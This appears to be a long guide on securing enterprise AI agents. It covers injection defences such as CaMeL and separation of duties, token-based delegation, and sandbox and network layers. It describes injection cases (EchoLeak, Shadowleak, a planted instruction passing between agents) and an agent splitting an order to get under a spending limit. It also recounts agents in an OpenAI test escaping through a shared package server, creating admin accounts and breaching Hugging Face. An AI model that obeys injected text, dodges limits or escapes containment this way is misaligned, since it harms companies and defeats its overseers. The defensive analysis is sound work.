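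Other failures were by design, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule forbids. In one case the agent completed a task that the rules should have stopped. It was told to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the large amount, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. This broke no rule because the amount was trusted data, and labels track only outside influence, so they can't catch a poor judgment based on trusted data.

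### What later work has improved

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, noticed that the FIDES planner isn't given the rules and often breaks them unnecessarily. Their system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the rules and makes it justify opening a hidden value. The planner can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one such confirmation replaces ten separate approvals, but a person who overlooks a hostile item approves it along with the rest.

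With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it cut the number of approvals for completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed with approvals fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. It also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The user tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to act on what it read.

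CaMeL checks a rule only when the agent reaches the tool call, which may be late in a long job. For example, a company may require its incident response team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only after the agent has done the earlier work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the model, which can repair the plan.

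CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole job, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". A check on a single call can't do this. A rule for the purchasing agent could require verification before any payment to a new account. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops to analyse them, so it will reject some safe plans.

The most serious gap in CaMeL appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect three agents and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

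The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly handled this text as data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and added an email to the outside address. Each agent worked as designed, but the text changed from data into an instruction when it passed from the orchestrator to the messaging agent.

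Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy where an agent can read untrusted data and include it in a request to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which go to the receiving agent's privileged model, and data, which travels separately with its labels. Software between the agents rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On average across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. These tests measured only whether an attacker could add actions, because the researchers had switched off the rules about where data may go.

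The company that runs the purchasing agent would need a similar safeguard between that agent and the stock-planning agent. If order updates include text from the delivery tracker, that text should arrive as data that the stock-planning agent's privileged model can't read.

### Separating the agent that proposes from the code that approves

Information-flow control tries to protect the planner from hostile text. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instead assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and asks how much damage other software can prevent. The design borrows a rule from accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. It has four roles:

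1. A planner proposes an action, preferably as a form with fixed fields for the operation, the file path and other details. This is easier to check than a line of commands, which an attacker can write in many equivalent ways.
2. A policy gate applies fixed rules and allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor carries out approved actions. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file contents that the gate examined.
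4. An auditor reviews the log, which the agent can't alter.

The whole system has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, few enough for people to read in full, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

Jing tested the design on a Windows computer with 313 cases, including ordinary work, plainly dangerous commands, and 117 workable attempts to disguise a dangerous command.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
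|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| A gate that examines the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

The last improvement came entirely from the sandbox, so separation of duties alone let through nearly a third of the disguised attacks. The sandbox also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) that the gate had approved, because it allowed the agent to write to fewer places than the gate did.

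The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since these were not the five attacks the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a different disk volume. The results come from one researcher and one computer, so other systems may differ considerably.

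Jing found two faults in the approval process by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. In an early version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents before the executor ran it. After the executor began rechecking the contents, the system blocked 90.3% of such tampering and forged approvals, up from 61.3%. Another version let the agent reuse an old approval.

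For comparison, Jing tested three models without the extra software, instructing them to require approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. By majority vote over the five runs, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, which is fair only if the agent might answer its own request. The figures therefore overstate the danger where a person is available to answer.

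The models were also inconsistent. Jing used the setting that is meant to remove randomness, but repeated judgements of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A test that runs each case once can therefore give a misleading picture of a control that relies on a model. The gate always makes the same decision for the same action and rules, so a reviewer can rely on a decision after checking it once.

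### Which design would have stopped EchoLeak?

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of these designs because it affected a widely used product. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world attack of its kind to need no click from the victim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security firm Aim Security found the flaw, Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and a US government database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and knew of no attack on a customer.

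The data moved in four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email that contained instructions for the assistant.
2. Copilot retrieved the email while working for the employee, who also had access to internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions, collected internal data and wrote it into the address of an outside server.
4. A request to that address delivered the data to the attacker.

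Plan-then-execute might not have stopped this attack. A plan to search the employee's files and write an answer would have been reasonable, and the answer could still have leaked the data. The dual LLM pattern has a similar weakness. If one quarantined model reads both the hostile email and the internal documents, it can put the secret in a link, and the privileged model will pass on the answer without seeing its contents.

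Map-reduce would have blocked the leak if each copy of the model had read only one document and returned only a short answer of a fixed type. The copy that read the hostile email would have had no secrets to send. But an assistant is much less appealing if it can't write a free-form summary of several documents.

The permitted-flow rule fits the problem better. Any text based on the internal documents would have carried those documents' list of permitted readers. The attacker's server was not on that list, so the rule would have blocked the request while still letting the employee read the answer.

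This works only if the system treats loading a link or an image as sending data. By default, FIDES checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, so a reply containing a hostile image link might have passed. Costa and colleagues say that designers can also check replies, and EchoLeak is a reason to do so.

A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail. An email contained a hidden instruction for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing data from them. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's monitoring might not have detected it. The ordinary check on tool calls would have been enough to stop this attack, provided that visiting a web page counted as sending data.

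### Do strict designs remove the reason for buying an agent?

Every design here restricts how an agent can respond to what it reads, but people buy agents to handle work that nobody can specify in advance. The AgentDojo results show that this is a serious drawback, because an agent that completes half of its tasks instead of 84% may not be worth its price.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair because many companies already make a person approve every consequential action, while the tests let the unprotected agent act without asking. When they counted only tasks that an agent finished without approval, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% with o3-mini, compared with 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. For a company that insists on approvals, a strict design therefore lets the agent do more on its own. The argument does not apply to a company that would have let the agent run unsupervised,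 but without the strict design, a stranger's email can control that company's agent.

The loss in task success also seems to shrink as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models are better at writing a complete plan before seeing the data.

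Better planning can't help when an agent's next step has to depend on text written by a stranger. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the workplace chat tasks as ones where the next step depends on what the agent reads, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. This objection is therefore much stronger for some jobs than for others, and a company should sort its own tasks this way before it chooses a design.

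An architect can also restrict an agent in some respects and leave it flexible in others. Kim and colleagues describe seven ways in which an agent can be more or less flexible, including the data it reads, the tools it uses, what it remembers and who determines its sequence of steps. For example, a research assistant that reads the whole internet can be allowed to choose its own steps if it has no confidential data and can't change anything.

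Fixed rules can be too loose as well as too strict. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. A restaurant-booking service needs the time and the number of guests, but not a guest's medical history. Tran and colleagues propose fixed rules for clear cases and an additional, context-based check for the rest. If a model performs that check, hostile text may mislead it too, so the safest design lets the model add restrictions but never override the fixed rules' refusals.

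The purchasing agent needs little freedom for most of its work. Its 60 daily invoices go through nearly the same steps, so a fixed program can match each one to an order and take the account number from the supplier file, while a quarantined model reads the varied layouts. Staff requests, such as Tom's for chairs, are less predictable. For these, an agent could search the catalogue and compare offers freely, as long as the finance system decides whether the order goes through.

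## With whose authority should an agent act, and when must a person approve?

The finance system can apply Tom's spending limit only if it can verify that an order for chairs came from Tom. The purchasing agent submits the order, so the agent has to prove both its own identity and that it is acting for Tom.

*Delegation* means letting another party use some of one's authority, with both names on record. Companies have handled delegation, authentication and authorisation for years. However, Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that their identity systems assume human users, whereas an agent may act for several people within a single task.

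### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's full login. For example, Tom might give the agent his password or run it on his laptop under his account. Both practices are common, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. The agent can then do anything Tom can do, including open his payslips and approve his team's leave, and the logs record its actions as Tom's. If an order for the wrong chairs appears under Tom's name, the company can't tell whether Tom or the agent placed it.

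The agent can also use a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person and is often shared by several programs. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant whose team, short of time, gives it an existing account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. The finance system can identify only the account, not the employee behind a request, so it can't apply any employee's limit. Anyone who can write to the agent can therefore try to use the account's permissions through it, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

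An agent is safer with its own identity and narrow authority delegated for a short time. NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating it. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly tell developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys.

| | User's login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
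| Name in the log | Tom | The account | The purchasing agent, acting for Tom |
| Limits that apply | Tom's | The account's | Tom's, the agent's and those of this particular grant |
| What a thief gains | All of Tom's access | The access of every program on the account | One kind of access for a few minutes |
| How to cut the agent off | Change Tom's password | Replace the key in every program | Remove the agent, with no effect on Tom |

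Delegation takes more work to set up. The company needs a service that issues the temporary credentials, and each receiving system has to support them. Some older systems accept only a password. The architect can put a gateway in front of such a system to hold the password, so the agent never has it.

Some work is not requested by any user. The purchasing agent's 60 daily invoices, for example, arrive from outside. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, suggests giving an agent like this a service identity with its own upper limit on permissions. Bradshaw would also name a sponsor, a person who answers for the agent. The company should keep this work separate from work that users request, because an agent processing a stranger's invoice has no reason to hold Tom's authority.

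### One order, followed through a token exchange

OAuth is the standard that lets someone connect a calendar app to their email without giving the app their password. The app instead receives a *token*, a digital pass that another system will accept. Token exchange, an extension to OAuth published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step.

1. Tom signs in, and the chat application receives a token that names him. Only the agent's application will accept this token.
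2. The orchestration has a separate credential that identifies the agent. A framework such as SPIFFE can issue it after checking which program is running, so nobody has to paste a password into a file.
3. The model produces a tool call to order the chairs. The orchestration sends both credentials to the *authorisation server*, the service that issues tokens, and asks for permission to create an order in the finance system.
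4. The authorisation server checks the credentials and the company's policy on what this agent may do for Tom. It then issues a new token.
5. The orchestration attaches the new token to the order. The model never sees the token, so hostile text can't persuade it to reveal one.

The new token contains these fields:

| Field | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The company's authorisation server |
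| Subject (`sub`) | Tom |
| Actor (`act`) | The purchasing agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | The finance system |
| Scope (`scope`) | Create purchase orders |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes after issue |

Nothing in the table gives the purpose of the order. The scope comes closest, but "create purchase orders" covers a thousand chairs as well as two. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can include details such as a single order of up to £480 from one supplier. Those details protect the company only if they come from a reliable source, such as a form that Tom fills in. If the model supplies them, hostile text can influence them too.

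The finance system itself checks the order before acting on it. It verifies the issuer's signature on the token, and checks that the token hasn't expired, is meant for the finance system and covers this action. It then allows the action only if Tom's permissions, the agent's permissions and the token all allow it. Tom may approve leave but the agent may not, and the agent may search contracts that Tom can't see, so neither action is possible with this token. Finally, the finance system adds the order to Tom's total for the week, because otherwise an order split into five could go through on five valid tokens.

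If the purchasing agent hands part of the job to another agent, the exchange happens again, and the next token can list the whole chain. Under the standard, the receiving system decides based on the user and the current agent, and treats earlier agents only as history. A weak agent therefore gains nothing from a trusted agent earlier in the chain. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to reduce authority at each hand-off.

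Tokens like these also show other systems who is behind a request. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. The finance system needs Tom's name, but the delivery tracker, which an outside firm runs, needs only an order number.

A valid token proves that Tom let the agent place orders, but not that he wanted this one. If a hostile web page causes the model to choose a fraudulent supplier, the order will still carry a genuine token. Delegation limits the damage to actions that both Tom and the agent are permitted to take, but the company still needs designs that prevent hostile text from influencing the agent's decisions.

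### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, which the companies had connected to their Salesforce databases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and that the attackers searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

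The attackers had broken into Salesloft's systems months earlier and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. They didn't have to mislead a model or guess a customer's password. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. Most were *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

Short expiry times help less here than they appear to, because many applications also hold a *refresh token* that can last for months and be exchanged for new short-lived tokens. A thief who takes the refresh token can make the same exchange. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that the token is useless without it. This works well if a token leaks through a log file, but less well against an intruder who can copy the key from the same server.

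Giving a token a narrow scope limits what a thief can do with it, however they get in. If a chatbot's token can only add new sales leads, nobody can use it to export old support cases. The company that owns the database can also set an alert for bulk exports, which a chatbot rarely needs. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, more than a year after the theft.

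### What the standards cover so far

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents inside a company. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The concept paper names candidate standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, but most of its detail consists of questions, such as how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources.

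An agent may need a person's approval even when every individual permission is correct. For example, an employee may be allowed to see each supplier's delivery record and each department's orders, but a table combining them might reveal a planned factory closure.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST then published the August blog post and, in October, a second one, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). It has also released a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, the NIST centre running the work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) In November, Galluzzo still described the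 demonstration project as planned. Architects therefore have standards for many of the parts, but no NIST example of a complete system to copy.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation. The November 2025 version makes authorisation optional. A tool server that uses authorisation over the web must receive a token with every request, reject any token meant for another server, and not pass the agent's token on to another service. Without these rules, the firm behind the delivery tracker could take a token it received and try it on the finance system.

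These rules check that a token is meant for a particular server, but they don't require its scope to be narrow, so a token that covers all of a server's tools will still pass. They also don't cover a tool that runs on the user's computer and gets its credentials there. MCP's *elicitation* feature lets the user supply more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could misuse it to collect passwords, and under the protocol's rules it should not be used for sensitive information.

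The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners adds a *registry*, a trusted list of agents with their keys and approved roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the list, and the company should regularly compare the list with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal unlisted agents, which a department may have launched without a review, and listed agents that are no longer running but may have left behind working credentials.

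The agencies also want a central policy decision point to check identity and permission for each request. Without this check, a five-minute token issued at 11:59 would still work until 12:04, even if the company removed the agent from the registry at noon. The check adds a short delay to every action, and all agents stop if the central service fails. For the purchasing agent, this trade-off is worthwhile because a late order does less harm than an unauthorised payment.

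An agent should also be unable to extend its own authority. The agencies would forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate to other agents without prior approval only if the delegated authority expires and the system records the whole chain of delegation.

### When harmless permissions combine

Suppose the company splits the purchasing agent in two. One agent reads contracts but can't send mail, and the other writes to suppliers but can't open contracts. A reviewer who examines them separately will find no way for either to leak a contract. But if the reading agent can send messages to the writing agent, hostile text in one supplier's contract could make the reading agent pass on a competitor's prices. The writing agent could then email those prices to the supplier, even though each agent has its own identity and every token is valid.

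A shared folder would work as well as a message. The architect therefore has to examine what groups of agents can do together. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of agents. A company with 40 agents has 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), not counting longer chains.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to search for dangerous combinations before launch. The method links two agents if their combined permissions span enough of the company and they can either communicate directly or pass information through a place where one writes and the other reads. It treats direct communication as two-way because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which may contain hostile text. An agent's effective reach then includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

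To measure the span, Parisel arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below it. For two actions on different systems, the score is

F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>,

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both systems, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Suppose the contracts have a multiplier of 1.75. If the contract store and the mail system belong to different departments, the smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so D = 0 and the score is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. If both belong to the purchasing department, D = 1 and the score is 1.75 × 0.125, or about 0.22.

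The company chooses the score at which the method flags a link. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the two agents in the first case but miss them in the second, although the leak would be just as damaging. Position in the organisation only roughly indicates harm, so a company would need to choose the threshold carefully or add rules for specific combinations. Parisel demonstrates the method on an illustrative company and describes the score as a measure of risk in the configuration, not evidence that data has flowed. The method is most useful for deciding which links between agents to examine more closely.

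Once the architect finds such a pair, the simplest remedy is to remove the link. If the agents have to communicate, the reading agent could return only fixed fields, such as an order number and a date, or the data could carry labels that the mail system checks.

### Narrowing permissions to the task

Even a single agent usually has more access than its current task needs. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world when their access exceeded their intended authority. One response is to issue permissions for each task and withdraw them when the task ends.

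Noyan's design sets an agent's permissions in three steps. First, a fixed list sets the maximum permissions for agents in each department. Then a *classifier*, a model separate from the agent, reads the user's request and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database can't send outside email or make web requests. The agent takes no part in these steps, because a compromised agent would invent reasons to get every permission.

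Hostile text in the request could still mislead the classifier. At worst, the agent would then receive every permission its department allows, except the forbidden combinations. But the combination rules apply to one agent at a time, so they would not cover the pair of agents in which one reads contracts and the other sends mail.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the whole design, but has published data for doing so. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might make, and a separate step labelled each with the permissions it needed, out of 15. A single reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 97.1% of 688 decisions. Most tasks need only two to four permissions, so two labellers who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance, in this case about 65% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*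 corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(97.1 − 65) / (100 − 65) ≈ 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Measured against the reviewer's labels, the model withheld 8.1% of the permissions that tasks needed and granted 1.3% of those they didn't. The reviewer rechecked the disagreements and found that half were the reviewer's own mistakes. Even after these corrections, the model's labels were completely right for only 85% of the requests. At that rate, a live system would start about one task in seven with too much or too little access. Real requests may be harder, since they refer to things that only colleagues know.

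The exercise also helped test the fictional company's access policy. In the first round, 46 requests needed a permission that the employee's department didn't have. After Noyan revised the policy and generated new requests, only three did. Some of this improvement came from giving agents more access. Three departments gained the right to read email, which exposes their agents to text written by strangers, and the data analysts' agents gained web access. The ban on combining web access with the database therefore matters more under the revised policy, but it would also stop an analyst's agent from adding live web data to a database report.

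Long tasks are the hardest to handle because the agent discovers what it needs as it works. An agent investigating a fault may start with a support ticket, then need to read the program's code, and then need to run it. A permission list based on the first message will either block the work or include nearly everything from the start. Noyan suggests that a company could first run the system in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The architect can then see how much ordinary work the rules would interrupt.

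### Human approval and its cost

When an agent needs a permission it doesn't have, it can ask a person. NIST warns that an agent that asks too often teaches people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to their phone until they accept one. NIST gives no figures for agents, but there is measured evidence from other approval screens.

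*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. In both browsers, people ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The difference between the browsers on connection warnings suggests that a warning's design and frequency affect how people respond.

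Agents may produce a large number of approval requests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Refusals were therefore rare, and people tend to stop reading prompts when refusals are rare. The figure alone doesn't prove that these users approved by habit, because most of the requests were probably reasonable.

Suppose an agent makes 600 tool calls a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each one. That takes 100 minutes, and ten seconds is too short to check an invoice. If only 12 of the calls need approval, the person can spend two minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes. Requiring fewer approvals can therefore take less time and be safer, provided the architect chooses the right calls to require approval for.

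ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve every high-impact action in advance. For the purchasing agent, impact and reversibility might give this result:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | Save a draft order. No approval. | Ask a supplier for a delivery date. Fixed rules limit the recipient and the contents. |
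| **High impact** | Place a £2,400 order that the company can cancel. The budget holder approves it. | Pay £18,000 into a new bank account. The finance director approves it after staff phone the supplier. |

An action can often be fully undone only for a limited time. Staff can correct a supplier's bank details at any time, but the correction helps much less after the evening's payments have gone out. An architect can sometimes extend that time instead of adding an approval, as with the ten-day hold on refund cheques. Deleting logs belongs in the last cell even though no money moves, because the company may lose its only record of what went wrong. The agencies advise holding every such request until a person has reviewed it.

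The system's designer has to decide which actions go in which cell. If the agent decides, an attacker can avoid approval just by adding a sentence saying that the payment is routine. Even without an attacker, the agent may misjudge, because asking for approval delays the task it is trying to finish. When Tom wanted his chairs by Monday, the agent split the order to get under the limit. The agent can ask for approval more often than the rules require, but never less often.

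The enforcement point should also generate the approval request from the actual tool call. If a model generates the request after treating a false invoice as genuine, the finance director might see "pay Brandt's invoice for lamps", which sounds normal. A request built from the finance system's records would show the amount, the account number, and that the company has never paid this account before. As in Jing's design, the approval should apply only to that exact payment.

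NIST also mentions reducing the number of approval requests by having a person approve a whole plan at the start, like an aircraft's flight plan. Tom's manager could approve a plan to buy ten chairs from one supplier for at most £2,400, and the agent could then place the order without asking again. The finance system has to enforce that plan, and a change of supplier should require a new approval.

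The approver also needs the authority to say yes. Tom can confirm that he wants the chairs, but he can't approve spending above his limit. If his manager is away, the request should go to a named deputy or wait. An unanswered request should never count as approval, even if waiting delays the chairs.

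## Where should an agent run, and what should it be able to reach?

Holding Tom's order for his manager's approval works only if the agent has no other way to buy the chairs. An agent runs on a computer that has files, other programs and a network connection. If the purchasing agent can open a supplier's website and finds a company card number saved on the disk, it can order the chairs without going through the finance system.

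Architects therefore put several layers of protection around a running agent. Each layer should still limit the damage if the one inside it fails.

### The layers, from the inside out

Suppose the company lets the purchasing agent write and run short programs to compare price lists in any format. One supplier's spreadsheet contains hostile text that leads the model to write a program that looks for passwords and sends them to a stranger.

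File access is the innermost limit. The program should be able to open only the price lists and a small scratch folder. Podala Narasimha gives a sample configuration for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of machines. It makes the rest of the disk read-only and leaves out the credential that Kubernetes normally supplies. A program that searches there for passwords finds none, even if hostile text has completely misled the model.

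The sandbox enforces those file limits. Many sandboxes are *containers*, which give a program its own view of the files and the network but share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A single flaw in that kernel can let a program break out. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, so a program that defeats it still has to get past the software separating the virtual machine from the host. Podala Narasimha recommends either a lightweight virtual machine or gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the host but slows down programs that constantly call on the operating system. He also recommends discarding each sandbox after one session, because a sandbox that serves several users can carry hostile text from one user to the next.

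Outbound network rules limit where a program can send data. They usually block every destination except a few named ones. If separate equipment enforces the rules, they still block unapproved destinations after the program escapes its sandbox. A firewall on the same machine may fail along with the sandbox.

Even a short list of allowed destinations leaves ways for data to leak. An agent that uses a rented model has to send its context to the model's provider, so any confidential data in the context leaves the company. Agents also need a lookup service that turns names such as "example.com" into network addresses. Podala Narasimha's sample rule lets agents look up any name. Lookup services normally pass unfamiliar names on to outside servers, so a misled agent could leak data by putting it in the names it looks up. Allowing lookups only for the destinations on the list would be safer.

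A company's agents may share several services, such as the lookup service and others that convert documents or supply software packages. These services often have their own network connections and credentials, so they need outbound limits too. If an attacker takes over the document converter, those limits can still keep the attacker from reaching the internet through it.

A *tool gateway* stands between the agent and the company's systems and checks every tool call, including its details. In Podala Narasimha's design, separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the passwords for those systems, and the agent never does. An intruder who escapes the sandbox can therefore still request an order through the gateway, but can't log in to the finance system and place one directly. If the gateway wrongly allows the order, the finance system's own limits still apply.

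Logs help people find out what happened after other layers have failed to prevent harm. The gateway and the finance system should write them somewhere the agent's machine can't change them. One way to reveal tampering is a *hash chain*, in which each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone deletes record 4, the fingerprint in record 5 no longer matches the record before it.

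Tallam tested this method by deleting one random record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed the rest because they removed the last record, leaving no later record to reveal the gap. An intruder is unlikely to choose at random and may well want to erase the latest entry, so 88.2% is too optimistic for a real attack. When Tallam also stored a verified fingerprint of the newest record, the system detected all 2,000 deletions. A company that stores fingerprints only once an hour could still lose up to an hour of records without noticing.

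The last layer is a way to stop the agent when everything else has failed. Podala Narasimha's version is a single rehearsed action that cancels the agent's credentials, shuts down its program, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. He argues that cancelling the credentials at the gateway is enough even if the program keeps running, because the agent has no other route to the company's systems, but this is true only while the other layers are working.

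He also suggests an automatic stop for agents that are merely making things worse. For example, an agent might keep restarting a website when the real fault is in its database. After a fixed number of attempts, the system would block further restarts and call a person.

### OpenAI's test environment in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI tested most of these layers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container, and separate controls governed the container's network access.

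The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetches packages from public sources and stores them. The agents were supposed to get packages from Artifactory instead of contacting those sources directly. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

Two features undermined this design. Many workloads shared an Artifactory credential that allowed agents to write files, so agents in separate runs and containers could leave messages for one another. Artifactory could also make requests to the internet, so an agent that found a flaw in it could use it to get out. Agents left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets.

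OpenAI had several chances to stop this.

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs |
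| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a month before the first of these alerts, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

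Scanning a network may look normal when the agent's job is hacking, which helps explain the decision of 27 June. A company should therefore decide before a test begins which events will end it. Contact between two runs that should be separate is a good candidate, because it means a boundary has failed, whatever the agents were trying to do.

The repairs after 5 July were sensible but too narrow. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. But agents could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet. By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents were online again, through what OpenAI says was a different flaw in Artifactory. Removing Artifactory's route to the internet would have protected against both flaws, even though the second was unknown when the repairs were made.

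OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

Responders also took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, from the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July until 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring, so a company should keep them where no agent workload can reach them.

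On 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. An agent that has had time to create accounts can keep its access after its original credentials are cancelled. The shutdown procedure should therefore include a search for new accounts, and the company should rehearse that search too.

### A way out through a shared service

OpenAI accurately stated that the test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents reached the internet anyway. A workload without direct access can still reach the internet through a shared service. To find out what an agent can reach, the architect has to trace the connections from the agent to each service, and onwards from each service to whatever it can contact.

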